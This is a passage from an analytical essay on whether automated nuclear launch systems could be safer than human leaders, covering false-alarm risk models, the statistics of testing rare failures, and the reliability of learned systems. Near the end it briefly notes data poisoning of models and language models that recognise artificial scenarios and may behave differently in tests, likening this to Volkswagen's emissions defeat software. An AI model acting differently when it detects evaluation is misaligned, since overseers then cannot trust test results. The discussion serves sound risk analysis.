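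The model divides the risk into two parts: λ = λ<sub>T</sub>P<sub>T</sub> + λ<sub>F</sub>P<sub>F</sub>. The first part, which covers deliberate first strikes, multiplies the yearly number of threatening events, such as wars and crises (λ<sub>T</sub>), by the chance that one provokes a strike (P<sub>T</sub>). The second multiplies the yearly number of times a state wrongly believes it is under nuclear attack (λ<sub>F</sub>) by the chance that it retaliates (P<sub>F</sub>). Better warning would mainly reduce the second part.

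### Once in 200 years

None of these models compares people with an automated launch system. To illustrate such a comparison, suppose that a serious false alarm reaches leaders 0.5 times a year, and that they launch on 1 percent of such alarms. People would then cause 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 mistaken launches a year, or one every 200 years on average. An automated system that replaced them would be safer only if it launched by mistake less often than that.

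Both inputs are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. The table shows how rare mistaken launches by the system would have to be.

| Serious false alarms | Leaders launch on 0.1% | Leaders launch on 1% | Leaders launch on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 years | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 100 years |
| One in 2 years | Once in 2,000 years | Once in 200 years | Once in 20 years |
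| Two a year | Once in 500 years | Once in 50 years | Once in 5 years |

An automated system that launches by mistake once in 500 years would be safer than leaders who face a serious false alarm every two years and launch on 1 percent of them. If the leaders launched on only 0.1 percent, the system would be four times as dangerous as they are. Nobody knows which rate is more realistic. Even ten serious false alarms without a launch would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with leaders who launch on a quarter of them.

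The two inputs must also refer to the same kind of alarm. None of the four threat assessment conferences around 1980 led to a missile attack conference. An analyst who counts all four must include the chance that officers dismiss the alarm, which greatly lowers the probability of a launch. Barrett and colleagues' averages of a third and a half apply only to alarms that have already convinced senior officers.

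Leaders would probably also behave differently in a crisis. Suppose that they launch on 0.1 percent of false alarms in normal times and 50 percent in a crisis, and that crises take up 0.1 percent of the time, roughly what Barrett and colleagues' inputs imply. A third of the risk from human decisions would then come from crises. If a government switched on an automated system only during a crisis, as Putin did in the British surveys, the system should be compared with frightened leaders. This comparison favours the machine, but a crisis could also make the machine less reliable, because forces move around more and an enemy may interfere with the sensors.

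In the illustration so far, the machine replaces the leaders. A government would more likely keep the leaders' power to order a launch and add the automated system alongside it, in which case the two risks add together. If people cause 0.005 mistaken launches a year and the system causes 0.002, the total is 0.007. The country is then more likely to launch by mistake than it was before, even though the system is more reliable than the people.

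Supporters of a Dead Hand reasonably reply that leaders who know a system will retaliate even if they die can afford to wait when a warning looks doubtful. If this halved the rate at which people launched on false alarms, to 0.0025 a year, automation would lower the total risk as long as the system launched by mistake less than once in 400 years. The argument works for a system that waits for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter does, but not for one that fires on early warning, because the missiles would leave before the leaders had finished waiting. Even with Perimeter, Barrett advised the United States in *False Alarms, True Dangers* to do what it could to make Russia less likely to activate the system, according to a summary by Baum (2020).

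### Why most alarms are false

Because nuclear attacks are rare, even an accurate warning system will mostly give false alarms. Suppose a real attack happens once in 500 years, and the system detects 99 percent of attacks but gives a serious false alarm every two years. Over 500 years, leaders would receive 250 false alarms and about one real alarm, so the chance that any given alarm is real is only 0.4 percent. If false alarms were ten times rarer, the chance would still be only about 4 percent.

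The chance that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck (1995), in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, treat the probability of an attack as a degree of belief, to be revised as signals arrive from imperfect sensors. If a crisis raised the chance of an attack within the next month to 5 percent, an alarm that month would have about a 54 percent chance of being real, even though the sensors had not changed.

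NORAD once used a fairly crude rule to judge whether an attack was under way. Barrett and colleagues quote the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that signs of attack from any two justified high confidence. In a tense period, intelligence might already point to an attack, so a single false sensor report could be enough to justify high confidence. Because NORAD feared sabotage, it would also have counted an unexplained sensor failure during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack.

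A computer could do this calculation more consistently than a frightened officer, but someone would have to give it an estimate of how likely an attack was before the alarm. That estimate is a political judgment and can change within hours. A system that fires whenever its sensors indicate an attack, without using such an estimate, treats every alarm as real, although nearly all alarms in peacetime are false.

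### False alarms and missed attacks

Engineers can make false alarms rarer by requiring more evidence, but the system will then miss more real attacks. Suppose a satellite network and a radar network each detect 95 percent of attacks, and each give a false alarm in 1 percent of months, independently of each other. If either network can raise the alarm, the system misses only 0.25 percent of attacks but gives a false alarm in about 2 percent of months. If the alarm needs a signal from both, false alarms fall to 0.01 percent of months, but the system misses almost 10 percent of attacks.

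According to *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, the right balance depends on how likely each error is and what would follow from it. If launching on a false alarm is *L* times as bad as failing to launch on a real one, a leader should launch only if the chance of a real attack is above *L*/(*L* + 1). If *L* is 100, the threshold is 99 percent, far above the 0.4 percent chance of a real attack in the peacetime example and the 54 percent chance in the crisis example. Someone who thinks failing to retaliate in time would be almost as bad as starting a war by mistake would choose a much lower threshold.

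The threshold also depends on whether the country can retaliate later. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, compared four American launch policies, ranging from waiting for missiles to land to launching earlier in response to a warning, and argued that the choice depends partly on how reliable the warning is. A missed warning does much less harm to a country whose submarines would survive an attack than to one that could lose all its weapons at once.

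People may have handled false alarms well partly because they tend to look for harmless explanations. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* warns that an enemy could exploit this tendency, for example by convincing officers that a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere was a meteorite. An enemy could also deliberately cause false alarms until officers became reluctant to report the next one.

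A fair comparison of human and automated launch decisions would have to hold the risk of a missed attack constant, because a computer or a president could avoid every mistaken launch by dismissing all warnings, including real ones.

### What decision support could change

Software that only advises could make mistaken launches rarer without adding a new way to launch. If better filtering halved the number of serious false alarms in the 200-year example, people would cause 0.0025 mistaken launches a year instead of 0.005. But if leaders trusted the remaining alarms more and launched on 2 percent of them instead of 1 percent, the rate would return to 0.005. An increase as large as the one in the Petrov-style experiment, about three and a half times, would produce a mistaken launch about every 114 years, which is worse than having no filter.

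Software could also help by giving people more time. If alarms take an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve, five extra minutes would reduce the number still unresolved by about three quarters. This assumes that leaders use the time to check the warning rather than decide sooner.

One way to gain time without AI is to keep missile submarines far from the other country's coasts. In a model by Barrett and colleagues, the median risk fell from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year if both the United States and Russia did this, and to 0.5 percent if only one did. The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing AI with such alternatives before adopting it.

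### Are leaders the larger danger?

Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, argues that researchers worry too much about machines launching nuclear weapons. He thinks political leaders are too confident in their own judgment to give away the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are even less likely to do so. He also thinks armed forces don't need AI for this, because it is most useful for finding and hitting moving targets quickly, while nuclear plans mostly cover large targets picked long ago. He cites a study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions.

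Singer believes AI makes nuclear war more likely by changing what people do. An arms race in AI makes governments feel less secure, and AI-generated deceptions have already fooled leaders of nuclear powers. AI also helps guide hypersonic glide weapons, which sensors detect late in their flight. He estimates that these weapons could leave leaders less than ten minutes to decide, instead of 15 to 30. If alarms take an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve, Barrett and colleagues' formula implies that cutting the decision time from 15 minutes to 7 would leave about ten times as many false alarms unresolved.

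Leaders can start a nuclear war deliberately, or by misjudging a crisis even when every sensor works perfectly. Eliminating false alarms would not reduce either risk.

Singer's confident prediction that no leader will ever automate a launch is less convincing. In a reply to his essay, one reader pointed to Perimeter as a precedent for automating retaliation and asked whether a leader with an exceptionally able AI adviser would really not consult it. Schneider's war games also suggest that people become more willing to automate when they fear losing control of their weapons. In any case, Singer addresses whether governments would build such a system, not how often it would fail.

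Even if leaders are the larger danger, that is a weak argument for an automated launch system. A leader would decide when to switch the system on and what should trigger it, and could probably still order a launch without it. Requiring a second official to agree to a launch, or giving leaders more time to decide, would address the danger more directly.

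## What testing can show about a system that must almost never fail

British MPs may have seen little extra accident risk in automation because they trust the tests that a military would run before relying on it. Tests can justify part of that trust, since engineers can check that the software follows its rules, copes with a broken sensor and doesn't mistake the moon for an attack. But a system that would launch by mistake once a century on average has about a 90 percent chance of completing a ten-year trial without a mistaken launch.

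### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians set this chance at 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 95 percent confidence, *n* clean trials rule out failure rates above 3/*n*, but no lower ones. At that confidence level, a thousand clean trials show that the system fails less than 3 times in a thousand. The approximation is a little too high when there are few trials. For ten trials it gives 30 percent, and the exact answer is 26 percent.

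The same rule works for time. A system that fails *r* times a year has probability e<sup>−*rT*</sup> of running for *T* years without a failure, so *T* years without a failure rule out rates above 3/*T*. In the earlier illustration, people caused one mistaken launch every 200 years. Showing that a computer would do better would take 3 × 200 = 600 years without a mistaken launch.

| Rate the system must beat | Years of testing with no failure | Years of testing with one failure |
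|---|---|---|
| Once in 50 years | 150 | about 240 |
| Once in 200 years | 600 | about 950 |
| Once in 500 years | 1,500 | about 2,400 |
| Once in 2,000 years | 6,000 | about 9,500 |

A test this long would also reject many good systems. One that launches by mistake once in 600 years on average is three times better than it needs to be, but has only a 37 percent chance of running for 600 years without a failure.

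Running many copies of the software at once doesn't help much. Six hundred copies connected to the same satellites for a year would receive the same data, including the same sunlight reflected off the same clouds. If one copy made a mistake, the others probably would too, so together they would provide about one year of evidence.

### The classic papers

Two papers from 1993 set out this limit for software in general. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system would run for more than a million years on average before failing. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

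Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different method. They calculated that someone who has seen a system work perfectly for a period *t*<sub>0</sub>, and has no other information, should put the chance of it working for a further period *t* at *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*). The chance that it will last as long again is therefore 50 percent. By this formula, a launch system that had run for 600 years without failure would have a 75 percent chance of lasting another 200.

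Fixing faults does not reduce the testing time needed by much, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. If a system had 25 such faults and each could trigger a launch, it would launch by mistake about once every 200 years.

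Civil airliners must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, which is stricter than the 200-year requirement, since 200 years is only about 1.75 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly ten hours a day builds up 600 years of flying in less than a year and a half. This experience comes too late to show before the first flight that the aircraft meet the requirement, but it can reveal fairly common faults quickly. An automated launch system would gain only one year of operating experience each year, and its first failure could be a nuclear strike.

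### Trials instead of years

Testers may be able to count trials instead of years. In the 200-year example, a serious false alarm occurs every two years, and leaders launch in response to one in a hundred of them. To do better, a computer would have to launch in response to fewer than one in a hundred, and 300 serious false alarms without a launch would be enough to show that it does.

Butler and Finelli allow for an exception when a system rarely receives inputs. If it receives one a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for even their billion-mission requirement falls from over a million years to 16 days. They thought this of little use for aircraft controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second. It would be much more useful for a system that made a decision only when a serious alarm arrived. At that rate, engineers could test 300 alarms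 in half a minute.

Finding 300 realistic alarms would be difficult. The four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 would supply only a few. Engineers would have to invent most of the others, and they would naturally invent the kinds they had already thought of. The 300 trials would also test only the response to recognised alarms. If the software read raw sensor data all day, it could in principle make a mistake when no officer would have seen anything unusual.

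Replaying old sensor data would avoid some of the guesswork. The United States has operated infrared warning satellites since about 1970. If every reading had survived, engineers could test a new system on some 56 years of real data, and a run without errors would rule out error rates above about one in 19 years. Running the same data again would add no evidence. The older data also came from different sensors, and any data engineers had used to build the system would not count as a test of it.

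### Four replies to the limit

One response is to simulate the centuries of operation that real-time testing would require. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper and agreed that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing possible. But such testing leaves doubt about whether the simulator and its definition of a right answer can be trusted.

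That doubt does not shrink as the number of simulated years grows. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the simulator leaves out a real condition that would make the system launch by mistake once in ten years. The expected rate from this possibility alone is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year, or once in 100 years. Even after ten million simulated years without a mistaken launch, that rate would be twice the rate for the people in the 200-year example. The conditions behind the real false alarms, such as moonrise over Norway and a chip that turned zeros into twos, are the kind a simulator might have left out.

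The second reply is redundancy. If three separately written programs decide by majority vote, the system fails only when at least two are wrong on the same run. If each program fails with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the system fails with probability about 3*p*<sup>2</sup>. Programs that each fail once in a million runs would then make a system that fails about three times in a trillion. Engineers could measure the reliability of each program and calculate the reliability of the whole system.

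Separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. According to Butler and Finelli, the average version failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Their later review with Peter Popov, *Modelling software design diversity*, still found clear evidence that using several versions has some benefit.

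The gain from redundancy is hard to measure because joint failures can be too rare to show up in testing. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, two versions of a program fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent. Engineers could test them for a century and probably never see a joint failure. Redundancy can also introduce faults. The first space shuttle launch, in 1981, was delayed because an earlier software fix had created a 1 in 67 chance that the shuttle's redundant computers would start up out of step.

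Formal proof is the third reply, and for a simple system it is the best one. Engineers write down exactly what a program must do and prove mathematically that the code does it. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that this is manageable only if engineers design the system with proof in mind. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini worried about errors in the proofs themselves, which are a much smaller problem now that computers check proofs of some of the hardest theorems in mathematics. They also worried that a proof applies only to a written description of the system and its surroundings, and this problem remains. A proof cannot reveal a problem caused by something the description leaves out, such as the moon.

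Proof could still make the 200-year threshold attainable, because it can support a belief that a system has no relevant faults at all, whereas testing only puts an upper bound on its failure rate. A rate of one mistaken launch in 200 years means a 22 percent chance of at least one over 50 years of service. If engineers were justifiably 90 percent sure that a system had no way to launch by mistake, the chance would be at most 10 percent however long it ran. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 2011 that evidence for the absence of faults is useful for systems with long lives.

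But that 90 percent would have to cover the sensors and the description as well as the code. This is imaginable for a few fixed rules that, like Perimeter's, require both signs of nuclear explosions and a broken link to the leadership. It is much less plausible for a system that launches on early warning, because even perfect software would launch on a false warning.

The last reply is that engineers already know a lot from similar projects. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for someone with no other information. If a method has produced a successful system in all *n* of its past projects, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Twenty successes out of twenty would give 95 percent. For automated launch systems *n* is zero, so the formula gives 50 percent, which expresses complete ignorance. Engineers could count warning systems or reactor shutdown systems as similar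 projects, but there is no agreed way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, still recommends statistical testing for the most critical software. Its guidance states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that regulators and engineers had not collected basic evidence on the alternatives either, such as how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

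A launch system need not reach aircraft standards to be safer than people. Littlewood and Strigini say of surgical robots that a moderately dependable machine can reduce risk if the people it replaces make many mistakes. How much testing a launch system needs depends on how often leaders would launch by mistake.

### How the United States tests nuclear weapons and AI

American safety standards for warheads, which date from 1968, set limits too strict for any test to confirm. In normal conditions, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must be below one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime. In an accident such as a fire or a plane crash, it must be below one in a million. By the rule of three, confirming the first limit through testing alone would take three billion warhead lifetimes.

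Engineers rely on simple physical design instead. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) describes the principles of isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. A barrier isolates the detonators from stray electricity. The switch through the barrier responds only to a signal that lightning or a short circuit would be very unlikely to produce. A vital component is meant to fail in extreme heat before the barrier does. No American weapon has produced a nuclear explosion by accident, even when bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed at Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland.

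The designers avoided software in this part of the weapon. If a metal barrier survives 800 degrees, engineers can be fairly confident that it will survive 600, and they can build in a margin. Software has no such margin, because it can handle a million inputs correctly and fail on the next one, which may look no more demanding.

Strict standards for one part of a system can also give a misleading impression of the whole. Around 1980, the physicist Richard Garwin proposed that 50 American missiles be ready to launch under attack, under a procedure decided almost entirely in advance. To show that this added little danger, he calculated the chance that random electrical noise would match the secret launch code. He found that even with a thousand false signals a minute, this risk would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. The calculation was correct, but it left out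 false warnings, software errors and faulty procedures. Causes like these produced every false alarm in the historical record.

Leveson gives an example from the US Navy of parts that worked as designed but were dangerous in combination. During a planned test, a pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's path, so the software, as designed, chose a missile in a better position, which was live. Testing the pilot, the software and the missile separately would probably have found nothing wrong.

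She concludes that nuclear command systems should use as little software as possible and no AI, because engineers cannot show that AI is trustworthy. She also credits the absence of disasters mostly to conservative engineering. That seems right for the warheads but too generous about NORAD's warning computers, whose errors officers had to catch.

The Air Force requires a special certification for software that could affect the arming or launch of a nuclear weapon. A team independent of the developer searches the code for anything that could cause an unauthorised or accidental action. This search can find faults that random testing would miss, but it depends on reviewers understanding what the code does. A machine-learning model may contain billions of numbers that no reviewer can interpret as they would code.

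The 2023 version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons in general, requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, and new tests after significant changes. It sets no maximum failure rate. A Pentagon manual from December 2024 covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop knew of no such guidance for nuclear command. They were least worried about AI whose outputs people could check without time pressure, a condition that an automated launch system would not meet.

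The Pentagon also has fewer independent staff to judge such tests. Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 to assess weapons independently of the programmes that buy them, and the office has reported on nuclear projects such as the Sentinel missile. In May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from about 94 people to 46, saying that it duplicated work done elsewhere. The cut weakens one reason to believe an official who says that a weapon has passed its tests, though it does not make any weapon less reliable.

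### Systems that learn

The rule of three assumes that the tests resemble the conditions in which the system will work. That assumption is less safe for a system that has learned from examples, because it may behave unpredictably when conditions change. At the CSIS debate reported in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, Paul Scharre pointed to self-driving cars that had performed well and then, without warning, driven into concrete barriers and parked fire engines.

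Even 600 years without a mistaken launch would be weak evidence of how a system performs in a crisis. If crises take up 0.1 percent of the time, those years would include only about seven months (0.6 years) of crisis. Seven months without a mistaken launch would rule out only rates above 3/0.6 = 5 mistaken launches per year of crisis. At that rate, the chance of a mistaken launch during a single 30-day crisis would be about 34 percent. A military that planned to switch on its system only in a crisis would need hundreds of years of crisis data, which would be too dangerous to collect.

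An enemy makes the problem worse by choosing the inputs. A fault that affects one input in a billion may never matter if the inputs come from weather and routine rocket launches, but an enemy who discovers it can trigger it every time. The Federation of American Scientists also warns of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from. A nuclear rival would have little reason to provoke a launch against itself, and would probably prefer to hide a real attack, but a third country or a terrorist group might want to provoke one. Tests can include known tricks, but they can't measure how often the system would fail against tricks nobody has invented yet.

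Consistency is a more ordinary problem. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Humanity's First Exam* by giving 18 current models 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

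The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. When all 16 answers had to be right, they averaged 86 percent, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92 percent.

If the errors had been independent, a model that was right 97 percent of the time would have got all 16 right only about 61 percent of the time. The real figure is higher because a model often fails the same question on every try. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got wrong. Taking a vote among several answers from the same model could remove many of the occasional errors, but not the persistent ones, where every vote would be wrong.

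Asking a different model would help less than one might hope, because models tend to fail on the same variants of a problem. In problem families where at least three models failed, the hardest variant accounted for 61 percent of the wrong tries, compared with the 43 percent expected if each model's errors had fallen on a random variant. Fifteen of the 18 models failed the same version of one spatial puzzle, though they rarely had trouble with the other three versions. Knight and Leveson found a similar pattern in programs written by people.

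About three quarters of the wrong answers involved seeing, especially judging positions and counting objects, which a warning system would also have to do. Tests on real satellite images gave similar results. In *EarthRecord* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 answered 226 questions about such images three times each. It was right every time on 193, wrong every time on 20, and inconsistent on 13. Five other leading models were each inconsistent on 11 to 28 questions.

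These figures do not measure error rates for missile warning. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and they tested general-purpose models without any tools. A specialised system that checks a radar track against a satellite track could be far more consistent. Human volunteers did no better on these questions. They got 91 percent right on the original versions, even after the researchers discarded questions that too many volunteers failed. Nobody asked the volunteers the same thing 16 times, so their consistency is unknown.

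The results show why a high average score is not enough. Raising the score from 97 to 98 percent adds only one percentage point but removes a third of the errors. A launch system would face many decisions in its lifetime, and a single error could be catastrophic.

Some systems also behave differently when they are being tested. Volkswagen engineers deliberately equipped diesel cars with software that detected the conditions of an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. Language models can also behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, since some of them note in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. If a model is more cautious when it detects a test, a thousand trials without a failure provide evidence only about its behaviour in tests.

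Making the test indistinguishable from reality would be a dangerous remedy with nuclear weapons, because engineers would have to feed a convincing simulated attack into the software that controls the launch. They would first disconnect the missiles, which might reveal that it was a test, and they would have to be certain that the fake data could not reach any live system. In 1979, a simulated attack run by NORAD's engineers accidentally appeared on the real screens.

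Developers also update learned systems often. After an update, the earlier clean test record is evidence about the new version only to the extent that it behaves like the old one. One engineer estimated that 20 to 50 percent of fixes to conventional programs in the 1980s introduced a new error. Developers could freeze a launch system to preserve its test record, but it would slowly become outdated as sensors, missiles and enemy tactics changed.

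### What drills show about people

American missile crews take regular written exams and practise in simulators. Inspectors watch them handle codes and launch orders, and the Air Force fires a few unarmed missiles from California each year. These checks produce useful statistics on routine procedures. If 300 officers each completed one carefully checked exercise a month, they would provide 3,600 trials a year. If none of them made a particular mistake, its rate would be below about one in 1,200. Cheating like that at Malmstrom would make error rates look lower than they are.

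Most of these drills test whether crews will launch when they receive a valid order. Crews also practise rejecting orders with the wrong codes, but nobody trains them to reject a properly coded order that was based on a false alarm. In 1973, Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

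Tests of the president's judgment barely exist. In a large exercise in 1982, the former secretary of state William Rogers played the president in place of Ronald Reagan. A president who takes part learns the procedure but knows that nobody will die. People in drills, like models that can recognise a test, may therefore behave differently than they would in a real crisis. Hawaii's false missile alert showed that making people believe a drill is real is just as risky as hiding a test from a model.

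Each new president also starts with no record. Earlier presidents' clean record is only partly relevant, because they had different temperaments and advisers. A computer is easier to test in this respect, because engineers can run the same version through a million simulated alarms, change one detail and run it again. Nobody can test a president that many times, or rerun a real alarm to see how the same president would have reacted with less sleep.

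People have a record of real operation, which no automated launch system has. Taken alone, some 60 years of American early warning without a mistaken launch rule out a rate above about one mistaken launch in 20 years. That falls far short of showing that the rate with people in charge is below one in 200 years.

A government could begin to close this gap by connecting the software to live sensors but not to any missiles, and recording every time it would have launched. The software would have to run for 60 years without an error to match the American record, but a serious error in the first year would be important evidence, obtained without launching a missile. Engineers could also count near misses, such as when two of three launch conditions were met. To estimate a launch rate from those counts, they would have to know how often the third condition would be wrongly met at the same time,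 which raises the problem of common causes again.

Drills provide good evidence about procedures but very little about judgment during a false alarm. Software tests have much the same weakness. Someone who trusts the tests could reasonably be less afraid of coding errors or broken sensors, but the tests could not show that a computer would launch by mistake less often than a president would.

### Tests in a rival country

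The computer in the British surveys was Russian, so even excellent tests could have reassured the MPs only if the MPs had known about the tests and believed the results. A state can publish a summary of its tests, but outsiders cannot tell which failures it left out. Even if the state let outsiders inspect the software, they would still need to know that the system was running the same version and that nobody had changed the launch threshold since. Full access would also help an enemy find ways to deceive or disable the system, which gives the owner a good reason to refuse.

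The owner may not want to reassure its rival completely, because fear of a mistaken launch can make its threat more effective. A British MP judging a Russian system could reasonably estimate a fairly high accident risk even if Russian engineers privately had good evidence that the risk was low.
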